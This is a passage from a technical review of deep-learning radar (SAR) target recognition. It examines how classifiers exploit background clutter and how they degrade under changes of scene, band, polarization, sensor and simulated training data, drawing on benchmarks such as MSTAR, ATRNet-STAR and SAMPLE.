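Geng and colleagues write that Schumacher's work on the QinetiQ images showed that clutter and shadow are both important in classification. According to Shaya, this work and a 2005 follow-up by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored highly because MSTAR's training and test images had identical clutter. Both papers contain warnings against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions, and both appeared more than a decade before deep networks reached 99% on the same test.

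### What trained networks use

*On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning* (Heiligers and Huizing, 2018) used Grad-CAM to check whether a convolutional network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR relied on the vehicle's surroundings. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image areas that most raise the score of the chosen class. Shaya reports that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

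Heat maps alone are weak evidence. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, cite research in which some widely used methods produced maps that did not depend on the network's parameters. They also warn that a correctly classified image and a similar, misclassified one can have much the same map. Removing part of the image and measuring the change in accuracy is safer.

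In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (2018), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone. According to Shaya, it scored over 40%, about four times chance.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network on whole chips and hid regions only in the test images. They started with AlexNet, an older convolutional network pretrained on photographs. To hide a region, they blacked out the target, its shadow or the clutter, using outlines computed from three-dimensional vehicle models.

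| Visible in the test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between classes. The network recognised 99% of ZSU-23-4 chips but only 6% of BTR-70 chips from the target alone. It recognised 70% of BTR-70 chips and 97% of ZIL-131 chips from the clutter alone, though Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may default to ZIL-131 when uncertain.

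These figures probably overstate the reliance on clutter. The network was not trained on images with blacked-out regions, and hiding the clutter blackens most of the chip, so part of the loss comes from the unfamiliar input. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% with segmented targets as the only input, which shows that the vehicle alone contains enough information for classification. The clutter region can also contain information about the vehicle, because some radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and their echoes can land outside the vehicle's outline. A network that uses those echoes is still recognising the vehicle, even though masking the clutter removes them.

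### Dividing the credit between regions

Li and colleagues measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the target (T), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and v is the network's score for the correct class when only some of them are visible. The three regions can be uncovered in six different orders. The Shapley value of clutter is the average rise in the score at the moment the clutter appears:

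$$\phi_C=\tfrac13\,[v(C)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16\,[v(TC)-v(T)]+\tfrac16\,[v(SC)-v(S)]+\tfrac13\,[v(TSC)-v(TS)]$$

The clutter comes first in two of the six orders and last in another two, so each of these positions has a weight of one third. The values of the three regions add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for a blank one.

If we assume a blank image scores 10%, the accuracies that Belloni and colleagues report give clutter a Shapley value of (23 − 10)/3 + (65 − 34)/6 + (27 − 16)/6 + (98 − 33)/3, or 33 percentage points. This is the average gain in accuracy from adding clutter, taken over every order in which clutter, target and shadow can be added to a blank image. The target's value is 41.5 points and the shadow's is 13.5, so clutter accounts for 37.5% of the 88 points that the full image adds.

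Li and colleagues tested eight networks on the standard MSTAR task. They used each network's raw class score instead of accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint noise instead of black.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
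| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

In four of the eight networks, clutter contributes more than the target does. ConvNeXt-Tiny has both the highest accuracy and the largest clutter share, so the standard score doesn't reveal how much a network relies on clutter. The shares depend on how the experimenter fills the hidden regions, and a noise-filled region is as unlike the training images as a black one.

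A network could use the target's brightness relative to its surroundings to tell classes apart. Li and colleagues computed each chip's signal-to-clutter ratio, which is 20·log₁₀ of the target's mean pixel value divided by the clutter's, and found that each class had nearly the same ratio in the training set as in the test set. On the four classes with the lowest ratios, the target region lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct class.

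To test whether the signal-to-clutter ratio was a cause of the networks' reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each image so that the ratio took a random value within the same 3 dB range for every class. Lowering an image's ratio from 17 to 12 dB, for example, means making the clutter 10^(5/20), or about 1.8, times as bright. The rescaling reduced the clutter's contribution, but networks with many parameters still relied on it. Li and colleagues conclude that these large networks also memorise the clutter's texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

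Geng and colleagues found a brightness cue in one of the easy angle tests, using ready-made JPEG images of the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4 at 17° and 30°. At 30°, the ground around the BRDM-2 was much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. A ResNet18 scored 97.2% on the JPEG images but only 65.3% on new test images that Geng and colleagues produced from the raw data with balanced contrast. When it was trained on balanced images instead, it scored 88.5%. The drop to 65.3% includes the effect of an unfamiliar image format, so the 8.7-point difference between 97.2% and 88.5% is a better estimate of the brightness cue's effect. High scores on the three-vehicle angle test may therefore depend partly on the ground.

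Geng and colleagues also replaced the clutter. They divided 175 clutter chips from the MSTAR programme, showing scenes such as grass, roads, trees and parking lots, into training and test pools. Then they cut out each vehicle with its shadow and pasted it onto a random piece of clutter. Networks trained on the original images scored only 50% to 60% on vehicles with new clutter. Because the replacement was real radar clutter rather than a blacked-out region, this result is stronger evidence that the networks depended on the original clutter. The pasted images are still artificial, since they have a seam around the vehicle and lack the echoes between vehicle and ground.

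### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

Shaya instead tested how well a network performs when the vehicle is masked out of both the training and test images. Because the mask is the same in both, the blank area is not new to the network at test time. The result measures how much class information the background contains, but not how much of it a network uses when the vehicle is also visible.

The mask is a square centred on the vehicle, 64 or 96 pixels wide on MSTAR and 80 on ATRNet-STAR, in chips of 128 by 128 pixels. The square is the same size for every chip in a given test, so it cannot reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya also adjusted contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise a bright vehicle would affect the brightness of its surroundings. ConvNeXt was trained separately on the whole chip, on the background outside the square, and on the contents of the square. In a fourth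 version, it was given only the position of the mask, to test whether a vehicle's class can be predicted from its placement in the chip.

The table shows the mean of three training runs. The MSTAR background figure is for the 96-pixel square, and the MSTAR vehicle figure is for the 64-pixel one. The last two columns come from ATRNet-STAR's scene-change split. The first of these covers held-out chips from the training scenes, and the second covers chips from new scenes.

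| Input | MSTAR | SOC-40 | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of cases from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. It scored only slightly higher, 74.9%, with the smaller square, so the information is not concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network without pretraining scored 61.8% with the 16-pixel frame and still scored 39.9% when Shaya narrowed the frame to 8 pixels.

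On MSTAR, most chips can be classified from either the vehicle alone or the ground alone. The two accuracies, 98.5% for the vehicle and 73.3% for the ground, therefore add up to far more than 100% and can't be read as shares of the score.

Background-only accuracy on ATRNet-STAR's SOC-40 is 25 times chance, even though the dataset includes several scenes to avoid this problem. The random split explains part of this. Shaya trained on about 30% of all the chips, so about 65% of test chips have at least one image from the same pass, in another polarization, in the training set. The network can recognise that exact piece of ground without having learned any general link between vehicles and places. This explanation doesn't apply to MSTAR, because its training and test images come from different depression angles.

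Some of the background accuracy may also come from shadows. If a pixel covers 0.12 to 0.15 m, the 80-pixel square reaches only 5 to 6 m from the vehicle's centre. At a depression angle of 15°, a van's shadow is longer than that, so its end can remain visible outside the square. Shadows cannot be the main cue, because background-only accuracy falls to 6.9% in new scenes with the same range of depression angles.

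### When the scene changes

The official scene-change split trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests in the city, the factory and woodland. Shaya's network fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Without the background, it scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background that helped on the training scenes lowered its accuracy elsewhere. Removing the background helped more in the city (22.2% to 30.2%) and the factory (23.9% to 32.5%) than in woodland (20.0% to 23.9%).

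Removing the background nevertheless recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost. A network given only the pixels inside the square still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. But most of the square is still background, because the median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the area of the 80-pixel square. A mask that followed the vehicle's outline might recover more. Walls and trees can also change the vehicle's own echo by hiding the vehicle or overlapping it through layover, which no mask can undo.

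Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the same split, and all did badly. Overall accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%.

| Network | SOC-40 | All new scenes | City | Factory | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 26.3% |
| MS-CVNets | 80.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
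| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Plain transformer | 76.4% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.3% | 2.0% |

The two most accurate networks on SOC-40, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, score at or near chance in woodland. HDANet scores 7 points lower than they do on SOC-40 but far higher in every new scene.

SARATR-X did poorly despite pretraining without labels on about 180,000 radar images, which might have been expected to teach it what a vehicle looks like. When Shaya repeated the masking tests with SARATR-X, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on SOC-40 with the vehicle removed, 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt. The gap appeared in every training run, although the two networks did equally well on whole chips. In new scenes, SARATR-X's accuracy rose from 16.8% on whole chips to 26.1% with the background removed.

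Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this. The comparison covers one such network, SARATR-X, and one training recipe, and Shaya had to enlarge the chips to fit the network's input size. It is also uncertain which network does better in new scenes, because ConvNeXt leads SARATR-X by 6 points in Shaya's tests but trails it by 3 in the official benchmark.

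### How much of the loss is due to the scene?

Besides changing the scene, this split has less than a third as many training images as SOC-40. The number of images alone probably matters little, because in Shaya's angle experiments ConvNeXt did well at its training angle with, on average, less than half as many chips per class as this split has.

The number of different views may matter more. The sandstone set contains 15,360 images, one for each combination of 40 vehicles, 12 azimuths, 4 depression angles, 2 bands and 4 polarizations. Each vehicle therefore has 384 images but only 48 viewing directions. For the 29 vehicles that do not appear on bare soil, the network gets no other viewing directions.

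The small number of views also inflates the starting accuracy of 96.8%. Shaya chose the held-out chips at random from the training scenes, so nearly all of them have another polarization of the same pass in the training set. The network is therefore being tested on views it has practically seen before. Testing it on new views of the same scenes would probably give a lower starting accuracy, and so a drop of less than 74 points.

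The city's finer azimuth sampling cannot be the main reason for the loss of accuracy there, because accuracy is just as low in the factory, which the radar imaged every 30°, like the training scenes. Shaya's network scored 23.9% in the factory and 22.2% in the city, and seven of the ten networks in the official benchmark did worse in the factory than in the city. The radar imaged the city every 5°, so if the city and training azimuths line up, a city image can be 15° away from the nearest training view, which is a large gap for a radar image. The factory's azimuths, though spaced like those of the training scenes, may not coincide with them, since Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles around there and collected data several times.

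A cleaner experiment would be to train one network on the factory and another on sandstone, with the same vehicles, views and number of images, and test both on images from a separate collection at the factory. Neither Shaya nor Liu and colleagues ran this experiment, so the share of the loss caused by the scene is unknown, although the 8-point gain from masking shows that the background causes some of it.

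### Remedies

Masking is the simplest remedy and lowers accuracy only slightly in familiar surroundings, by 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 on SOC-40. It also brings an ordinary ConvNeXt close to the best network in the official benchmark. However, Shaya centred the masks on boxes that annotators had drawn. In use, a detector would have to supply the boxes, and its errors would reduce the gain. A tight mask would also remove the shadow, which holds useful information about a vehicle's shape. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% on MSTAR using shadows alone.

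HDANet is trained to classify the vehicle and also to mark which pixels belong to it rather than to the surroundings, a task called segmentation. Liu and colleagues credit segmentation and an improved attention mechanism for HDANet's lead in new scenes, but they did not test the two changes separately.

Complex-valued data, which record each pixel's phase as well as its brightness, also seem to help. The two networks that use them, LDSF and MS-CVNets, came second and third. LDSF also builds a graph of the vehicle's scattering centres, which may explain its lead over MS-CVNets. But both networks used 32-bit slant-range data, while the other eight used 8-bit ground-range images, so the benefit could come from finer brightness values instead of phase. Both did poorly when the depression angle changed. At 60°, LDSF scored 12.7%, well below ConvNeXt, and MS-CVNets scored even lower.

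Varying the training backgrounds gave the largest recovery on MSTAR. When Geng and colleagues also pasted new clutter into the training images, accuracy on vehicles with new ground rose from between 50% and 60% to over 90%. With two different backgrounds for each training image, accuracy was roughly the same as on the original data. Random shifts may also help. Belloni and colleagues found that a network trained without them depended more on the background for several vehicles, including the BTR-70 and the 2S1.

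Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two common networks became less accurate on MSTAR as the crop around the vehicle included more background. They added a term to the training objective that is meant to keep the background out of the learned features. But more background does not harm every network when the ground stays the same, since Shaya found that ConvNeXt did slightly better on whole MSTAR chips than on the vehicle square.

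The MSTAR remedies still need to be tested in scenes as varied as those in ATRNet-STAR. Shaya proposes comparing several of them there, including gradually dimming the background, pasting vehicles onto other ground, and penalizing attention outside the vehicle's box. Pasting could teach a network to ignore unfamiliar ground, but it would not reproduce a wall that blocks the radar's view of half the vehicle.

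## What happens when the radar's band, polarization, resolution or platform changes?

Two radars can produce different images of the same truck, even from the same direction and on the same ground, if they differ in wavelength, polarization, resolution or noise. If one is on a satellite, its orbit also limits the angles from which it can view the truck.

### What each setting does to the image

ATRNet-STAR contains X-band images taken at a wavelength of 3.1 cm and Ku-band images taken at 2.1 cm. A vehicle's corners and edges appear in the same places in both bands, but their relative brightness changes. In the scattering-centre model, amplitude is proportional to f^α, where f is the frequency, so a corner of three plates (α = 1) becomes 1.5 times stronger relative to a sphere (α = 0) when the radar switches from X to Ku band. The ground's brightness can also change, because a surface reflects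 most of the energy away from the radar if its bumps are lower than about λ/(8 sin δ), where λ is the wavelength and δ is the depression angle. At 30°, this limit is 8 mm in X band and 5 mm in Ku band, so fine gravel can look dark in X band and bright in Ku band.

Polarization is the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates. The HH and VV channels record echoes with the same polarization as the transmitted wave. Flat plates and upright corners mostly return this kind of echo. The HV and VH channels record echoes whose polarization has switched, which come mainly from tilted edges, repeated bounces and foliage. HV and VH are nearly identical when the same radar sends and receives.

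Resolution determines how many separate cells cover the target. A car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 m covers 360 cells at 0.15 m resolution, 90 at 0.3 m, about 8 at 1 m and one at 3 m. Dudgeon's minimum for template matching is 50 to 100 pixels, so 1 m resolution is too coarse to tell cars apart by that method. A ship measuring 150 by 25 m covers 3,750 cells at 1 m, but only about 9 at 20 m.

Speckle grows with the signal, but receiver noise adds roughly the same power everywhere in the image, so it hides weak echoes and fills in the shadow. Unlike resolution, the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse with distance. Doubling the distance reduces it by a factor of eight if the antenna and transmitter power stay the same.

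Satellites usually produce coarser images than aircraft, though the best come close. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) used 60 images of five airports, taken by the German satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X at a resolution of 0.23 by 0.58 m. The satellites viewed the airports from 38° to 74° above the horizon, much more steeply than the 15° and 17° of the standard MSTAR test. Three of the five airports appear in only two viewing geometries each, because a satellite repeats the same tracks.

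### Band and polarization on ATRNet-STAR

In ATRNet-STAR's band test, Liu and colleagues trained networks on X-band images and tested them on Ku-band images, and also did the reverse. In the polarization test, they trained networks on HH images and tested them on the other three channels. Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy in all of these tests.

| Network | SOC-40 | X band → Ku band | Ku band → X band | HH → other polarizations |
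|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 70.5% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 63.1% |
| LDSF (uses phase) | 88.2% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 55.1% |
| MS-CVNets (uses phase) | 80.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Plain transformer | 76.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 53.6% |

The two best networks score 7 to 11 points lower when the band changes than they do on SOC-40, and 12 to 13 points lower when the polarization changes. Part of this gap comes from the smaller training sets. Shaya's ConvNeXt, trained on about as many images as the band test provides, scored 90.8% on SOC-40, only 2 points more than the official ConvNeXt scored after the change from X to Ku band. The two training recipes differ, but changing from X to Ku band probably lowers ConvNeXt's accuracy by only a few points by itself.

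Networks trained on HH polarization are more accurate on VV than on HV or VH. SARATR-X scored 87.5% on VV, 83.1% on HV and 83.3% on VH. The HV and VH scores are nearly equal, as the physics predicts.

Detectors lose about as much accuracy as classifiers when the band changes, but more when the polarization changes. The best detector, based on SARATR-X, has a mean average precision of 95.5 out of 100 under standard operating conditions (SOC-40). This falls to 87.5 when it is trained on X band and tested on Ku band, 83.7 when the bands are swapped, and 75.3 when the polarization changes.

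A newer network has nearly closed the gap. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, took a transformer pretrained on photographs and trained it further on 367,285 unlabelled radar images. Part of this training teaches the network to produce the same description of a spot in the image before and after artificial speckle and contrast changes. After fine-tuning, the network scored 98.4% on the band test and 96.6% on the polarization test.

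However, its pretraining included many of the test images, without their labels. The pretraining set contains all 68,091 training images of SOC-40, a random 70% of the dataset that covers both bands and all polarizations. The polarization test uses 73,014 of the dataset's 97,375 images, so at least 43,730 of them must also be in the pretraining set. Wu and colleagues write that they excluded test images, but that cannot be true of the polarization test. The high scores therefore apply to an operator who already has many unlabelled images from the new band or channel.

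Changes in viewing angle reduce accuracy far more. When trained at a depression angle of 15° and tested at 60°, ConvNeXt scores 21.3% and XuanJian-DINOSAR scores 59.6%, though the same overlap probably raises the second score.

### Why networks that use phase lose more

The two networks that use phase, LDSF and MS-CVNets, score 17 to 27 points lower than on SOC-40 when the band changes from X to Ku, and 32 to 33 points lower when the polarization changes. Liu and colleagues attribute these drops to the sensitivity of phase, which they also blame for losses when the viewing angle changes, and to the extra processing that made the brightness images clearer.

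An echo's phase is 4πR/λ, where R is the distance to the scatterer, and the radar measures only the remainder after full 360° turns are subtracted. Moving a scatterer 1 cm farther away changes its phase by 230° in X band and by 350° in Ku band. The phase differences that a network learns between parts of a vehicle in one band are therefore wrong in the other. Changing the polarization also alters these differences, because a corner formed by two plates, such as a truck's side and the ground, shifts the VV echo by 180° relative to HH, while a corner formed by three plates does not.

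The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of phase, because LDSF and MS-CVNets, which use it, also started without pretrained weights. HDANet, which uses neither phase nor pretrained weights, scores 26 points lower on the polarization test than on SOC-40, fairly close to the drop for the two phase networks. The lack of pretraining may explain much of their drop on that test. On the band test, HDANet drops only 10 points, so phase is a more likely cause of the other two networks' losses there. Retraining LDSF without phase would give a clearer answer.

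### What the band test leaves out

The band test changes the wavelength and keeps almost everything else the same. Liu and colleagues mounted antennas for both bands on a drone and imaged the same vehicles at the same sites, probably recording both bands on the same flights. Both bands have a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz and therefore the same range resolution. The same software formed the images, and the receivers have similar noise figures. Switching to a different radar system would change several of these factors at once.

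The shared sites may also raise scores in the band and polarization tests, since Shaya's masking experiments showed how much a network can learn from familiar ground. A wall or kerb stays in place when the wavelength changes, so a network could still recognise a vehicle's surroundings. Nobody has published a background-only score for either test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Resolution and noise

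No ATRNet-STAR test changes resolution or noise, and studies of resolution often change something else too. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) pairs aircraft images from TerraSAR at 3 m with images from Gaofen-3 at 1 m, but TerraSAR uses X band and Gaofen-3 uses C band. The paper's vehicle images come closer to isolating resolution, because the 0.5 m and 0.1 m sets both come from FARAD, an airborne Ka-band radar. These experiments measure how well a detector finds targets, which is easier than identifying their type.

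Researchers usually test the effect of noise by adding it artificially. Fu and colleagues added white Gaussian noise to MSTAR images at several signal-to-noise ratios. This keeps the vehicle, ground and angle fixed, but a noisier radar would usually differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues left simulated noise out of their benchmark. They describe A-ConvNet as highly accurate in many test setups but not robust to noise.

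Pulella and colleagues measured how speckle affects a network that picks out one aircraft type at one airport in real satellite images. On the raw images, it found 95.7% of the 93 test aircraft, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. On images filtered to reduce speckle and average neighbouring pixels, it found all 93, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, which amounts to four fewer misses and two fewer false alarms. The filter also removed sidelobes, which are false streaks around bright points, so speckle may not account for the whole gain.

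### From one satellite radar to another

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) directly tests transfer between satellites, using images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. One set of images comes from Gaofen-3, with a resolution of about 1.5 m, and the other from the European satellite Sentinel-1, at about 20 m. The study compared six pretrained networks, keeping each one fixed and training a small classifier on its output.

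Most of the ships are cargo ships, so the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the three classes. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Network | Gaofen-3 only | Sentinel-1 → Gaofen-3 | Sentinel-1 only | Gaofen-3 → Sentinel-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARDet100K | 73.4% | 32.0% | 53.2% | 36.8% |
| SARJEPA | 58.3% | 30.5% | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| SSL4EO | 57.5% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 39.7% |
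| DOFA | 56.6% | 31.6% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| ScaleMAE | 50.9% | 33.1% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| Prithvi | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 43.4% |

None of the networks trained on Sentinel-1 images does better than chance on Gaofen-3 images. Prithvi classifies almost every ship as a cargo ship, so its ordinary accuracy is still 64.5%, the share of cargo ships in the Gaofen-3 set.

In the other direction, DOFA does slightly better than when it trains on Sentinel-1 itself. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because DOFA recognises 60% of the fishing vessels but only 2% of the tankers, and the Sentinel-1 set contains just 139 fishing vessels. (Awais and colleagues list 139 tankers and 1,825 fishing vessels, but their accuracies are consistent only if these two numbers are swapped.) DOFA's macro-F1, which also penalises assigning a label to the wrong ships, falls from 47.1% to 29.6%.

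Both satellites use C band, so wavelength can't explain these failures. Resolution differs by a factor of 13 and is probably a major cause, especially since every network does worse on Sentinel-1 images even when it has trained on them. The mix of ships also differs, with tankers making up 6% of the Gaofen-3 set and 25% of the Sentinel-1 set by the corrected counts. Blurring the Gaofen-3 images to 20 m before training would help separate these causes, but Awais and colleagues did not try it.

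A small number of labelled images from the new radar may not be enough to train a good classifier from scratch. In *Cross-Sensor SAR Data Generation Using Diffusion Models and Feature Migration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with aircraft images from two satellite radars. Their ResNet50 scored 57.1% when trained only on the few real images from the newer satellite, Fucheng-1. They then generated extra images in the style of Fucheng-1 to enlarge the training set.

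Features can transfer between radars more easily than a finished classifier. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) describes a network trained on images from SETHI, an airborne radar of the French aerospace agency ONERA. Without further training, the network's features clearly outperformed a ResNet34 trained on MSTAR when only a few labelled MSTAR images were available. The method still needs those few labelled images from the new radar.

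### From aircraft to satellite

Liu and colleagues recorded some satellite images of the ATRNet-STAR vehicles at the same sites, but are holding them for a future version of the benchmark. Until they release them, researchers cannot use the benchmark to test how a vehicle classifier trained on drone images performs on satellite images. For a classifier trained on MSTAR's standard images, switching to satellite images would change the viewing angle substantially as well as the radar, because the satellites in Pulella and colleagues' study viewed their targets at least 21° more steeply than MSTAR's radar did in those images.

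Even with the same satellite radar, a classifier can lose accuracy at angles missing from its training data. Pulella and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network to find one aircraft type at one airport. It found 99% of the aircraft in a random test split, but only 66% when they trained it without images at incidence angles of 40° to 45° (measured from the vertical) and tested it on those angles. However, when the network had to tell four aircraft types apart, its accuracy, averaged across the types, was higher at the unseen angles (95%) than in the random split (82%). Some types had only a handful of test aircraft, so a few images could change that average considerably.

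Even when a satellite images the same airport from the same angle for years, the ground changes. Pulella and colleagues trained InceptionV3 on images from the other seasons and tested it on winter images, most of which showed snow. It found only 53% of the aircraft of one type. Snow can be as bright in a radar image as an aircraft's fuselage and tail.

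## How well do classifiers trained on simulated radar images recognise real vehicles?

Most of the losses described so far occur because the training images lack some condition that the test images have. Collecting the missing images is expensive, and for another country's tanks it may be impossible. The obvious alternative is to simulate them with a program that computes the radar image from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. Engineers can then choose the angle, the ground and the equipment, and they know the right label for every image. Keydel and colleagues' model-based recogniser made such predictions one at a time, during recognition. Researchers now compute thousands of images beforehand and train a network on them.

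Networks trained only on simulated images recognise up to 88% of the standard MSTAR test chips, compared with about 99% for networks trained on measured images. Published accuracies for training only on simulated images range from 20% to 95%, and much of that spread comes from how favourable the test is.

### From a vehicle model to a radar image

A simulator starts with a mesh, which models the vehicle's surface as flat facets. The engineer gives each facet a material with a set reflectivity and places the vehicle on a model of the ground. Solving the full electromagnetic equations for a whole vehicle is too slow for making thousands of images, so the simulators in these studies use approximations that work when the wavelength is much smaller than the object.

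*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two such programs from the French company Scalian DS. The newer one, Salsa, traces a dense bundle of rays from the radar's direction as they bounce between facets, up to five times in this study. At each ray's last facet, it computes the strength and phase of the wave that returns to the radar. The older one, MOCEM, searches the mesh for shapes that return strong echoes, such as plates and corners formed by two or three plates, and computes each echo from a formula. It ignores everything else in the mesh.

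Both programs then place the echoes on a grid by range and cross-range to form an ideal image, blur it to the radar's resolution and add receiver noise. A slower method computes the echo of every pulse along the flight path and processes them as a real radar would. Both programs instead compute echoes for only one antenna position, in the middle of the sweep, so they can miss the flash from a flat side that faces the radar only briefly. A real image would contain that flash even if it came 1° from the middle of a 3° sweep.

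Simulation speed matters because a library needs so many images. MOCEM took two weeks on two desktop computers to produce 21,600 images. Salsa produces the same number in about seven minutes on one graphics card, according to Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. At that rate, the 295,000 views needed to cover one vehicle with ten optional pieces of equipment would take about an hour and a half.

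Networks trained on Salsa images remained fairly accurate even when the simulation used sparse rays. Accuracy was about the same whether each ray represented 1 mm² or 1 cm² of surface, with the best result, 85%, at 1 cm². It was still 79.5% at 100 cm² per ray, but fell to 41.6% at 1,000 cm².

Errors in the vehicle model matter more than coarse ray tracing. At a wavelength of 3 cm, placing a part 7.5 mm too close to the radar can make two echoes cancel in the simulation when they would reinforce each other on the real vehicle.

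### SAMPLE and its results

The standard test of simulated training data is SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. Its public part contains 1,345 pairs of images, each a measured image from the MSTAR programme and a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same direction. Five of its ten classes are also in the usual MSTAR set (2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23-4). The other five are American: the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 infantry fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 tracked carrier. The images cover azimuths from 10° to 80° and depression angles from 14° to 17°. Researchers usually train on the 806 simulated images at 14° to 16° and test on the 539 measured images at 17°. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio later added the rest of the public MSTAR images in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*.

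SAMPLE was designed to remove every avoidable difference between simulated and measured radar images, so that researchers could study the differences that were left. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers repaired vehicle models from the MSTAR programme, then used photographs and notes from the collection to put each hatch, door and piece of equipment where it had been when the radar images were taken.

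The simulated images still differed from the measured ones. The simulated ground is flat and empty, with a statistically rough surface, while the real ground had rocks, plants and varying soil. The model vehicles have no dents or dirt. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, also found that the simulated ground has weaker speckle than the measured ground and a different average brightness. These differences dramatically reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet, a common convolutional network, when SAMPLE's makers trained it on simulated images. The same type of network was nearly perfect after training on measured images.

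Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, tried to close this gap without any measured training images. They used general techniques that discourage a network from relying on fine details of its training set:

- Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels of each training image.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal features at each training step.
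- Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, which makes the network less overconfident.
- Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- A cosine loss replaces the usual training objective with one that compares only the direction of the network's output with that of the correct label.
- Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error.

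A plain ResNet18 trained on simulated images correctly classified 63.8% of the measured images. Label smoothing, mixup, cosine loss and adversarial training each raised this to between 76% and 80%. Gaussian noise and dropout together raised it to 88.3%, and adding label smoothing brought it to 91.1%. Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95% by averaging the predictions of several networks. These results alone suggest that simulated training images can nearly replace measured ones.

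### Why SAMPLE flatters simulation

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) argues that the SAMPLE dataset gives simulated training images two advantages they would not have in the field. The first is that its vehicle models copy the individual vehicles in the test images, down to the position of the hatches. An operator would have a model of a T-72, but not of the particular one the radar sees.

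The second advantage is that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. A system in use cannot do this, because the vehicle must be identified before a matching simulated image can be chosen. Finding the vehicle's true centre without that match is difficult in radar, since only part of the vehicle is visible.

The limited range of azimuths may also help, because it leaves out views from directly in front, behind and to the side, where large flat surfaces face the radar and the image changes fastest.

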